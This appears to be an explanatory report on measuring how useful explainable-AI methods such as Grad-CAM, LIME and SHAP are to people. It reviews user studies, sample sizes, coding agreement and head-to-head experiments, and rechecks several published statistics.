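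### Two routes to the same repair

Suppose the charity's classifier keeps labelling mallards on lawns as geese. Nearly all the mallards in its training photographs are swimming, so it has learned to rely on water to recognise them. The charity gives the problem to two developers. Dana has a viewer that shows a Grad-CAM map for any photograph. Omar has a dashboard that combines LIME maps with a search for similar training photographs and a tool for editing parts of a picture.

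| Step | Dana, with the viewer | Omar, with the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks at the maps for 60 mallards, some with correct labels and some with wrong ones | Opens one mislabelled mallard and searches for similar training photographs |
| 2 | Notices that the maps for correct labels often cover the water | Finds plenty of geese on grass and no mallards |
| 3 | Sorts the mallards by background and counts the errors on grass | Puts a pond behind the mallard, and the label changes to "mallard" |
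| 4 | Asks an ornithologist whether the birds on grass differ in any other way | Repeats the edit on ten more photographs |
| 5 | Adds 300 photographs of mallards on land and retrains the classifier | Adds 300 photographs of mallards on land and retrains the classifier |
| Time | 3 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |

In the typology's terms, Dana judged single predictions (T1) until she saw a weakness (T5), while Omar tested the influence of one factor (T4). An experimenter could score how well Dana reads heatmaps, but couldn't score her on Omar's decisive step, which was an edit, because her viewer has no editor. The two developers share only the last step, which they reach after solving the problem.

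Scoring a step that both tools allow can be misleading too. Suppose 20 developers use each tool, and both tools let them test a suspicion about the background. With the dashboard, 18 developers run the test and 12 of them interpret it correctly, which is 67%. With the viewer, only five think of running it, and four interpret it correctly, which is 80%. The viewer looks better on this step, although only four of its users reached the answer, compared with 12 dashboard users. The five were probably the most able in their group. Random assignment made the two groups of 20 comparable, but the 18 and the five selected themselves after they had started using the tools.

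Developers also differ in how they debug. The practitioners in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) used monitoring dashboards, print statements, data logs and small tests. One had written scripts that put the details of every failure into a table, and another preferred to ask ChatGPT for code and refine it. Any new tool would have to fit into these different routines.

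Challenges to a decision vary even more, since one applicant may ask the bank for more information while another goes straight to a lawyer. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts discussed the explanations that European data protection law requires, including charts from the attribution method SHAP. Some found the charts uninformative or possibly misleading, but still considered them partly suitable for customers who want to contest a decision, because the charts show where to inquire further. One expert thought that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". Such a chart would score low on a comprehension test even if it started a successful challenge. Counting successful challenges would not be much better, because success also depends on the law, the other evidence and the lawyer.

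### Few experts and one result each

A controlled experiment is still possible when people take different routes to a repair. If the charity randomly assigned enough developers to the two tools and timed their repairs, the difference in average times would be a valid estimate of the tool's whole effect, whatever steps people took. The argument that results will come from observation therefore also has to assume that there are seldom enough developers for such an experiment.

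Suppose repair times have a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and the dashboard saves 20 minutes on average. By the earlier formula for sample size, the charity needs

$$n \approx \frac{15.7 \times 60^2}{20^2} \approx 141$$

developers per arm. At two and a half hours each, that is about 700 hours of expert work. With four developers per arm, the smallest average saving that the charity could expect to detect 80% of the time is about two hours, and the true figure is larger because the formula is too optimistic for such small groups.

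Recording only success or failure does not help. If all four developers succeed with one tool and all four fail with the other, the p-value is $2/70 \approx .03$, because there are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four and two of those are this extreme. If one developer in the failing group succeeds, the p-value rises to .14. With three developers per arm, even a perfect split gives a p-value of .10.

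The choice of fault also limits what the experiment can show. If every developer repairs the same fault, the experiment resembles one in which everybody judges the same photograph. Recruiting 141 people per arm would then show which tool is better for finding this classifier's over-reliance on water, but not which is better for finding duplicated records or wrong labels. Each extra fault requires another long session.

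Shorter sessions are cheaper, but they can end before the behaviour under study is complete. *XAgen* (2025) compared a new tool for debugging multi-agent AI workflows with a combination of system logs and an existing monitoring tool. Participants had 20 minutes per session, too little time to fully revise the workflow. Partly for this reason, they rated the feature for giving feedback to the workflow as the least useful.

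### How observation works

In a **think-aloud session**, people say what they are thinking while they work, and a researcher records their words and their screen. If Dana mutters that the map is highlighting the water again, the recording shows when she first became suspicious. *Responsible Institutional Analytics* (2026), which used the method, names two known weaknesses. People may behave differently because they have to talk, and it is hard to infer real understanding from what they say. The first is a particular problem when studying explanations of models, because an explanation is supposed to make people stop and reason, and having to talk may do the same. A tool can therefore seem more thought-provoking in the session than it would be in ordinary use.

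In a **contextual inquiry**, the researcher watches people where they work and asks about what they are doing as they do it. The work is real, but the researcher usually does not know the model's faults either, so it can be hard to tell whether the person has found one. Some researchers therefore bring their own model with known faults, which makes the work less realistic.

**Semi-structured interviews** follow a list of topics but leave room for further questions. They can cover events that nobody could schedule, such as a failure last month, but they rely on memory. *Debugging as Evidence-Driven Reasoning* (2026) used interviews of 30 to 45 minutes with nine people who write or inspect code for data work. It looked for patterns across fields and did not try to estimate how common they are, which is appropriate for a sample of this size. If three of nine people mention a problem, the 95%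 confidence interval for its frequency runs from about 7% to 70%. Even this interval assumes a random sample, but these nine came from email outreach and professional networks.

Interviews are better than experiments at discovering what people need from a method. Boggust and colleagues interviewed a radiologist who worried about methods like LIME, whose maps vary from run to run, because a diagnosis can depend on small areas of a scan. A model developer saw the variation as useful, since several maps might reveal several reasons for the same prediction. An experimenter who assumed that stable maps are better would have had no reason to look for this disagreement.

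**Long-term case studies** follow a few people for weeks or months, with repeated interviews and records of use. Unlike a single session, they can show whether Dana still opens the viewer after the novelty wears off. They take the most time, and the model, the team and the tool may all change during the study.

All these methods produce recordings and transcripts, which researchers code with labels such as "doubts the map" or "tests a suspicion". Since one researcher might see doubt where another sees confusion, two people often code the same material separately and compare the results. Simple agreement is a poor measure when a code is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 answers and each marks ten as expressing doubt. If they marked them at random, they would still agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance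 $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the coders agree on 94 answers, kappa is $(.94 - .82)/(1 - .82) \approx .67$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A high value shows that two people can apply the code the same way, but not that a participant who sounded doubtful had doubts.

Observation can also produce numbers. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) rated how closely biologists inspected an AI system's work as 0 (not at all), 1 (a glance), 2 (a close look) or 3 (repeated inspection). It averaged the ratings from 209 events to give each participant an inspection score. The study also compared the resources people said they had relied on with those they used during the session, which is not possible with interviews alone. One participant in the main study was also a co-author and may have inspected the work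 more carefully than an outsider would.

### Eleven data scientists and a doctored dataset

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), a study of how data scientists use interpretability tools, shows most clearly what observation can add. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. They then built six of these problems into a contextual inquiry with 11 others from the same company.

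Each participant received a notebook of runnable code with a dataset, a trained model and one of two tools, chosen at random. The dataset came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six people used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a chart of the curves shows how the model works. Five used SHAP charts of a more complex model. After exploring freely, participants answered questions about the data and the model. Kaur and colleagues counted a problem as found if the answer expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more tests.

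| Problem | How it appeared | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to the average, 38, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours divided into four broad groups | 3 of 11 |
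| Too few cases to debug | A request for improvements based on 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average. The two they found most often were a question about old data and a request they could recognise as unreasonable, neither of which was a fault in the data. Participants had 44 chances to find the four faults that Kaur and colleagues had put into the data, and they found 11, an average of one each.

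Most people missed most faults, and the recordings help to explain why. One participant, using the GAM, noticed that age 38 had the largest positive effect on income and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". This person read the chart correctly and would have passed a test on the influence of different factors (T4), but mistook a sign of damaged data for a fact about income. Another participant ran a separate statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test and the SHAP chart were based on the same altered data, so their agreement could not show that the data were sound.

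Kaur and colleagues say people misused the tools by trusting them too much and using them to explain away oddities. Some trusted a tool because it was public and popular. Two participants instead made little use of their tool, one of them after failing to understand how SHAP calculates its scores. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. A developer can use these findings to improve SHAP, for instance by adding a warning when a curve has an isolated spike.

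Eleven people are too few to measure how common misuse is, and groups of six and five are too small to establish which tool is better. Kaur and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment, a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. They randomly assigned people to the GAM or SHAP, and to ordinary charts or manipulated ones that showed the least important features as the most important. Participants who saw GAM charts read them more accurately and with less effort than those who saw SHAP charts. The two tools came with different models, but the models were about equally accurate.

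The survey also suggested that uncritical acceptance was not limited to the 11. About two thirds of the 197 respondents rated the model as more ready than not for deployment. The manipulated charts did not significantly lower this rating, although they did lower respondents' confidence that the model was reasonable. Only 5.6% could accurately explain the scores on the chart for a single prediction. To reach so many people, however, Kaur and colleagues had to replace the notebook with prepared charts and the results of common commands. They could therefore measure how people read and judge these charts, but could not observe how they debug a model.

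Two of the researchers coded the survey's open answers for suspicion and agreed perfectly (a kappa of 1) on a sample of 12%, about 24 people. Few participants expressed suspicion, so this agreement probably depends on a handful of suspicious answers. That adds a little uncertainty, but the setting adds more. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that the notebook may not have been realistic enough and that longer studies might find different behaviour. People may also look harder for faults in their own model than in one a researcher gives them for an hour.

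### Eight engineers who could edit the model

A more recent study gave people a tool that could change the model as well as explain it. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers debug CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their tool splits CLIP's internal representation of an image into components, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as women or written words. Each component has an activation $a_j$, which measures how strongly the image triggers it, and the tool computes its attribution for the output $y$ as

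$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

A user can then adjust a setting $m_j$ between −1 and 1, which replaces the activation $a_j$ with $a_j(1 + m_j)$. A setting of −1 switches the component off, 0 leaves it unchanged and 1 doubles its activation. Labarta and colleagues call this steering. If a component has a high attribution but switching it off doesn't change the prediction, the user has reason to doubt that it was decisive.

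Participants thought aloud for about 40 minutes while they worked on two faults. In the first, words written on an image overrode what the image showed. In the second, replacing a man with a woman moved the prediction towards a lower-status job, for example from "doctor" to "nurse". For each fault, participants began with the attributions alone and received the steering controls later.

Seven of the eight participants identified the first fault, and all eight identified the second. With steering, all eight corrected the predictions in both cases, including people who had not worked out what the fault was or which component caused it. If Labarta and colleagues had scored only the corrections, everyone would have received a perfect score, and the results would not have shown the difference between repairing a prediction and understanding it. Someone could succeed without understanding because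 switching off one high-scoring component after another may eventually change the label.

The corrections were also narrower than Dana and Omar's, because steering changed the prediction for the image on the screen, while retraining changed the classifier for every mallard. Participants themselves warned that a correction might not work for other images and might have side effects elsewhere.

Labarta and colleagues found that all eight participants moved from inspecting attributions to testing their ideas by intervention, and that six based their trust mainly on how the model responded. The first result is not very surprising, because the second phase gave people controls made only for intervening. The second is more informative, since participants could have used the controls and still judged the explanations by their plausibility. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that practice may account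 for some of the change, because steering always came after the attributions. Giving half the participants steering from the start would separate the effect of steering from that of practice, although four people per group would be too few to establish the size of either.

### Scoring an objective anyway

Some researchers reject the idea that objectives are unsuitable for scoring. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) counts an improved ability to debug a model among the measurable benefits of interpretability, citing a 2015 paper by Kulesza and colleagues. A formal version appears in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, where Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) define the value of an explanation $\xi$ for improving a model as

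$$M(\xi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(AI^+)\big], \qquad AI^+ = \mathrm{Improve}(AI \mid H, \xi)$$

Here $H$ is a person, $AI$ is the model before the work and $AI^+$ is the model afterwards. The function $\phi$ measures whatever the improvement is meant to achieve, such as accuracy, robustness or fairness, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over people and models. The formula does not include the steps between $AI$ and $AI^+$, so Dana and Omar would receive the same score for the same repair. This makes sense if the charity only cares about the classifier.

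The formula is difficult to apply because it requires an average over many people and many models, while a typical study has a few dozen people and one model. It works best when everyone can start from the same model and a single number can describe success.

*EXMOS* meets both conditions. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 people with experience in caring for diabetes patients, including nurses, paramedics and trainees, to improve a model that predicted diabetes. The model had learned from the records of 768 women and was 80% accurate on test data. The records had genuine defects, such as a suspicious number of zeros. Participants saw one of three dashboards, assigned at random:

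- The data-centric dashboard summarised the training data, its distributions and its defects.
- The model-centric dashboard showed the importance of each feature, computed with SHAP, and the main rules behind the predictions.
- The hybrid dashboard showed both.

Participants had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy. They could remove features and set limits on values by hand, or choose from a list of automatic corrections, and then retrain the model as often as they liked. Their score was the accuracy of their best version.

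| Dashboard | People in the analysis | Share who improved the model, as reported | Successful attempts by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centric | 25 | 59.25% | 64% |
| Model-centric | 27 | 40% | 46% |
| Hybrid | 18 | 88.8% | 75% |

Click records support the premise that tools change what people do. The model-centric group clicked on the automatic corrections about half as often as the data-centric group, a significant difference. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to the lack of information about data quality on the model-centric dashboard. They could still compare the final accuracies because every participant started from the same model and worked towards the same number.

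The paper's main result is that the hybrid dashboard was significantly better than both others, but the published figures support only its advantage over the model-centric one. The comparison uses the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the participants' scores. For the hybrid and data-centric groups, with 18 and 25 people, the test statistic of 142.5 gives a p-value of about .04, not the .004 in the paper. This misses the significance threshold of .0167, which is corrected for three comparisons. The difference between the hybrid and model-centric dashboards meets that threshold, with a p-value of about .002.

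The percentages don't fit the group sizes. No whole number of people is 40% of 27 or 59.25% of 25, but 10 is 40% of 25 and 16 is 59.26% of 27, so either the two percentages or the two group sizes were probably swapped. If the group sizes were swapped, the hybrid result still passes the threshold against the model-centric group and still misses it against the data-centric group.

Missing participants are a more serious concern. Bhattacharya and colleagues assigned 92 people to the dashboards and later excluded 22 who had not finished the task or the questionnaire. If each group began with about 31 people, the hybrid group lost about 13 and the others about six and four. The hybrid group also reported the highest workload, so the people who gave up may have been those who found the dashboard overwhelming. *EXMOS* does not give the original group sizes, so uneven assignment could explain part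 of the difference in dropout. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the model-centric dashboard helped at all.

Despite these problems, the accuracy scores were useful because they gave the only reason to prefer the hybrid dashboard to the model-centric one. In the questionnaires, the three groups did not differ significantly in trust or in their understanding of the system, and the hybrid group found the work harder. A designer with only those results would have chosen one of the simpler dashboards.

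To learn why the dashboards worked differently, Bhattacharya and colleagues interviewed 30 other people, ten for each dashboard, who had explored the system for five minutes. Several didn't need a ranking of features because they already had their own. One said that nurses consider glucose the most important variable and don't consider insulin important, whatever some specialists think. Another saw the accuracy rise after a change but could not tell why from the model-centric charts. A third saw the zeros in the data and suspected a problem with the system, not the patients. These comments suggest that knowledge of the subject becomes useful when people can see the data, which helps a designer more than a ranking of three dashboards does.

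Sixteen of the 30 interviewees supported the view that model-centric explanations are insufficient on their own, but only ten had used the dashboard limited to such explanations. At least six were therefore judging a dashboard they had not used.

*EXMOS* used an objective small enough to score. Fifteen minutes with sliders and a single target is closer to a long task than to the work of a team that maintains a medical model. Participants could also get closer to the target by making changes that no clinician would want. For example, removing a medically important feature could raise accuracy by chance, especially since people could try many versions and keep the best. If the test data made up a fifth of the records, one more correct prediction would raise accuracy by 0.65 points.

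Watching the scored participants would show whether they had repaired the data or just found a lucky setting. Bhattacharya and colleagues interviewed different people from those they scored, so the interviews cannot be used to tell which the 70 scored participants did. In a better design, researchers would record every participant's screen, score the final models, and have two coders who do not know the scores judge whether each change addressed a real defect. The researchers could then interview the people whose models improved for no apparent reason.

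## What head-to-head experiments have found

No attribution method has reliably beaten its rivals in experiments with people. Some experiments have a clear winner, but a different method often wins when researchers change the photographs or the task. Several experiments compare one kind of saliency map with no map, or maps with another kind of explanation, so they are little help in choosing between attribution methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME.

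The experiments from 2018 to 2023 are dated, because newer image classifiers have surpassed the ones they used. They still matter because they cover methods and datasets that the later experiments left out.

### Maps against no maps

In 2018, researchers developing a rival kind of explanation, based on concepts such as "striped", tested saliency maps on 50 Mechanical Turk workers. They had trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption printed at the bottom. The caption always named the object in one version of the data and was random in another. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, and the researchers estimated which it used by testing it on photographs without captions.

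The workers saw maps from Integrated Gradients and from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of a photograph. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and gave the more important one the higher rating 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Whenever one method led people to the right answer, the other did not, so neither was better overall. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The researchers compared these ratings with scores from their own method, which doesn't show that people would have done better with that method's explanations.

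In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found a small benefit from showing people saliency maps. Their 64 participants, who had a technical background, predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones along with the network's results. Half the participants also saw maps of those 12, made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. Participants with maps made 60.7% of predictions correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = .045), a difference of about half a standard deviation.

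Even the better group did poorly. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. The participants did not know these proportions, but their errors suggest that they overestimated the network's accuracy. They correctly predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses.

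The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. In the group with maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, compared with 54.6% in the group without maps, who more often mentioned general properties such as colour or background. A map cannot easily show that a photograph's contrast or lighting affected the output, so it may draw attention away from a real cause of errors.

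Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared maps with a different kind of explanation as well as with none. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, a network's label and its confidence score, and judged whether the label was correct. Half worked on ImageNet photographs and half on photographs of 120 dog breeds. A third of the labels were correct, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes on adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to fool the network. Each person worked in one of five arms, with these average percentages of correct judgements:

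| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most striking object, computed without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small regions of a photograph that best support the label. The nearest neighbours are the three training photographs with the same label that the network represents most similarly to the one being explained.

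On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly. Grad-CAM was only half a point ahead of maps that contain no information about the classifier. The nearest neighbours were 3.5 points ahead of Grad-CAM, about half a standard deviation, because they often made a wrong label obvious. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and three photographs of real lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. But Nguyen and colleagues do not report a significant lead for the neighbours over the confidence score alone.

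On dog images, no explanation improved average performance, and people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or nearest neighbours than with the confidence score alone. Most participants could not tell similar breeds apart, so three nearest-neighbour photographs of the wrong breed seemed to confirm the classifier's answer.

Nearest neighbours were a poor aid when a third of the photographs were adversarial, but they were the best aid for unaltered dog photographs. Nguyen and colleagues estimated accuracy on the unaltered photographs, weighting easy and hard cases by their share of the full dataset. People shown nearest neighbours were the most accurate, at 82.9%. A simple rule that accepted any label above a certain confidence reached 81.1%, and people shown heatmaps or only the confidence score did worse than the rule.

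Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw nearest neighbours averaged 76.7% accuracy, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. This matches the result for lay people, but the groups were tiny, and a t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of around .09.

### Six methods on three datasets

Colin and colleagues compared more attribution methods than any of the other experiments here. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their screening, about 30 in each arm. The task was the forward simulation described earlier, with no maps during the test. Colin and colleagues score a method by its utility, which is the accuracy of people trained with the method divided by the accuracy of people trained without it:

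$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a photograph $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied the same examples without explanations. After five examples from the husky and wolf classifier, people with Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6% of outputs correctly and people without maps predicted 55.7%, so the utility is 77.6/55.7, or 1.39. The overall score comes from the area under the curve of utility after 5, 10 and 15 examples, and is close to the average of the three ratios.

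| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Scores in bold are significantly better than scores with no explanation. Occlusion covers the photograph patch by patch and records how far the model's score falls. "Gradient × input" multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value.

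Grad-CAM went from first place on huskies to last on foxes, while plain gradients went from joint last to first, but the differences on foxes were not significant. The change between huskies and leaves is much harder to attribute to chance. Averaged over the three sessions, people with Grad-CAM predicted the husky classifier 16.9 points more accurately than people with plain gradients, but the leaf classifier 2.2 points less accurately. This 19-point change is more than four times its standard error, which is about 4.5 points based on the published analysis of variance. That standard error leaves out variation between photographs, of which each person judged only 21 per dataset, and the two methods compared are an extreme pair.

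The likely reason is that people had to discover different things in each task. The husky classifier relied on the background, and a coarse Grad-CAM blob over snow is enough to reveal that. The leaf classifier relied on details such as veins and the leaf's edge, which a coarse grid blurs. Colin and colleagues' further explanation for the foxes is that a map shows where to look but not what matters there. If the map highlights the ears of both a kit fox and a red fox, people still don't know whether the classifier uses their shape, size or colour.

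Utility scores are not comparable between datasets. People without maps correctly predicted about 75% of the leaf classifier's outputs, so even perfect predictions would give a utility of only 1.33. No method could have reached the 1.34 on leaves that Grad-CAM scored on huskies.

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method they tested, because it was the only one that significantly outperformed giving no explanation on two datasets. This criterion exaggerates small differences. On the leaves dataset, Integrated Gradients passed the test with a utility score of 1.11 and Grad-CAM failed it with 1.10. Averaging the three utility scores for each method puts Grad-CAM first with 1.11 and SmoothGrad second with 1.09. The significance tests also compare each method only with giving no explanation, so they don't show whether SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM is better.

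HIVE, an evaluation that Kim and colleagues published in 2022, is one of two other studies from this period that add little to the ranking. According to Kares and colleagues, it found that people with Grad-CAM maps predicted better than chance, but it did not test whether performance differed between saliency methods.

In the other, the 2023 experiment by Im and colleagues, 43 people with some machine learning experience did the two tasks described earlier, choosing between two vehicle detectors and predicting the effect of blur. One group had no maps. The others had SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or artificial "oracle" maps, either during training only or during the test as well.

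| Explanation | Choosing a model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |

SmoothGrad had both the best and the worst score for choosing a model, depending on whether people could see the maps during the test. On one task, people who had SmoothGrad maps on screen throughout scored 19 points lower than the group without maps. On the other task, they scored 6 points higher.

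These figures suggest that the task and the timing of the maps matter a lot, but they are very uncertain. Each group had only about six people, and no group differed significantly from the one without maps after correction for multiple comparisons. The published confidence intervals, around 10 points either way, are probably too narrow, because they match a calculation that treats 90 answers from six people as if they came from 90 different people.

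### Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME in 2025

Kares and colleagues ran the experiment closest to what the first half of the rule describes. They compared similar attribution methods on one classifier, assigned participants at random and scored their answers. In each of 12 trials, participants saw three photographs from one ImageNet class, such as a breed of dog or a type of vehicle, each with its attribution map. Participants estimated what percentage of the class the classifier labels correctly, then judged which of six further photographs it would label correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust on scales from 1 to 5.

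| Average result | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimating accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong judgements of photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |

Participants estimated accuracy better with Grad-CAM than with Guided Backpropagation, by 2.2 points (p = .03), or with LIME, by 3.2 points (p < .01). The published confidence intervals imply that participants' average errors had a standard deviation of about 5.1 points, so these differences are about 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations. Guided Backpropagation and LIME did not differ significantly.

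The differences between methods are moderate by the standards of psychology but small in practice. Each participant made 72 judgements of single photographs. About 27 were wrong with Grad-CAM and about 29 with LIME, while random guessing would have produced 36 errors. Grad-CAM's lead over LIME on this measure was statistically significant, but its lead over Guided Backpropagation was not.

The experiment had no condition without maps, so it cannot show whether any of the three methods helped. People may estimate a classifier's accuracy from the photographs alone, for instance by noticing small or partly hidden objects. If so, an average error of 18.1 points would reflect what people know about photographs as much as what they learned from Grad-CAM.

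Kares and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM's lead may also come from how they displayed its maps. They drew them over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's maps showed the photograph only faintly and Guided Backpropagation's had no photograph behind them. People with Grad-CAM could see at once which part of the object a colour covered, while the others had to match the map to a separate photograph in their heads. To reduce this advantage, Kares and colleagues placed the original photograph directly above each map. They also argue that the display's effect may be small, since people did not prefer one method. This is weak evidence, because a display can make a task easier without making people like it more.

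Participants answered the comprehension questions after random assignment, so the groups may also have lost different numbers of people. The published confidence intervals imply groups of about 47 people for Grad-CAM, 50 for Guided Backpropagation and 69 for LIME. Random assignment alone would produce groups at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so chance is a reasonable explanation. But if more people failed the questions in the Grad-CAM group, the loss may exaggerate Grad-CAM's lead. The two reported sample sizes, 168 and 166, differ too little to matter much.

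None of these problems shows that Grad-CAM's lead is false. Kares and colleagues cite a similar result from Morrison and colleagues, who found Grad-CAM more helpful than LIME in a game. They also cite a study by Khadivpour and colleagues in which people were about equally accurate with the two methods, but it had only 20 participants, who each made five predictions per condition. The evidence is therefore most consistent for the comparison of Grad-CAM with LIME, but it comes from few studies.

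### What people like and what helps them

The participants in the 2025 experiment performed differently with the three methods but liked them about equally. LIME users had the largest errors and also the highest trust in both the maps and the classifier, though the difference in trust was not significant. Of all participants, 96% agreed that they had developed a good understanding of how to use the maps, yet they misjudged more than a third of the photographs. An engineer choosing a method by user satisfaction alone would have had no reason to prefer Grad-CAM.

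In a 2026 experiment by Prabhakaran and colleagues, 43 participants named the object in a partly masked photograph and, in a separate task, chose the most interpretable of several maps shown side by side. The methods differed greatly in how often participants chose their maps, but only slightly in how well participants named the objects.

| Method | Objects named correctly | Chosen as the best map |
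|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | Not reported |

Grad-CAM ranked first in the naming task but was the least popular method. Its 2-point lead over MorphoSHAP in naming could easily be due to chance. The whole study had 976 trials, and even if all of them had been naming trials, divided equally among the four methods, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 7 points. People chose MorphoSHAP about four times as often as Grad-CAM, a gap far too large to be due to chance, although MorphoSHAP did not help them name more objects.

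One possible reason is that MorphoSHAP outlines whole shapes, and a clean outline looks more like an explanation than a blurred patch does. People may also find such a map easier to use. They named objects fastest with MorphoSHAP, which would help someone who checks hundreds of photographs. The experiment shows that how much people like a map can differ from how well they recognise an object with it. It doesn't show which map helps people understand the model, because naming the object does not test whether they can predict the classifier.

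In two experiments, people most often preferred the method developed by the team running the study. Rashid and colleagues introduced ShapBPT, which came first in 51% of the rankings they collected. When Prabhakaran and colleagues compared ShapBPT with their own method, MorphoSHAP, ShapBPT was the favourite in only 24.6% of choices.

This pattern could arise without either team doing anything wrong, since researchers usually publish a new method because it improves on older ones, and they may have designed it to look clear. But they also choose the photographs, the colours and the wording of the question, and they know their own method's settings best. The two studies agree on ShapBPT and Grad-CAM, the one pair that both included. For every vote for Grad-CAM, ShapBPT received about 1.5 in Rashid and colleagues' study and about 1.6 in Prabhakaran and colleagues' study. People's preference for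 ShapBPT over Grad-CAM may therefore be fairly stable, but neither study shows that ShapBPT would help them work better.

### The results side by side

The table gives the size of each main difference in a unit that suits the study. In it, η² is the share of the variation in scores associated with the arm, and SD is the standard deviation. All the studies listed above Kares and colleagues date from before 2025.

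| Study | Task | Arms | People | Result | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned photographs, 2018 | Judge whether picture or caption mattered more | Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | 50 | Neither reliable | 52% correct, with 50% from guessing |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Predict whether a network reports an animal | LRP or no map, with or without scores | 64 | LRP beat no map | 5.6 points, η² = .063 |
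| Nguyen and colleagues, ImageNet | Judge a label | Two attribution methods, classifier-blind map, neighbours, confidence only | 161 | Neighbours beat Grad-CAM | 3.5 points, 0.5 SD |
| Nguyen and colleagues, dogs | Judge a label | Same as for ImageNet | 159 | Confidence only beat Extremal Perturbation and neighbours | 5.0 and 4.5 points, 0.5 and 0.4 SD |
| Colin and colleagues, huskies | Predict the output | Six methods, placebo, no map | 242 | Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad beat no map | η² = .089 |
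| Colin and colleagues, leaves | Predict the output | Same as for huskies | 240 | Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients beat no map | η² = .042 |
| Colin and colleagues, foxes | Predict the output | Same as for huskies | 241 | No method beat no map | Not significant |
| Im and colleagues | Choose a model, predict the effect of blur | SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, oracle, no map | 43 | No significant difference from no map | From −19 to +12 points |
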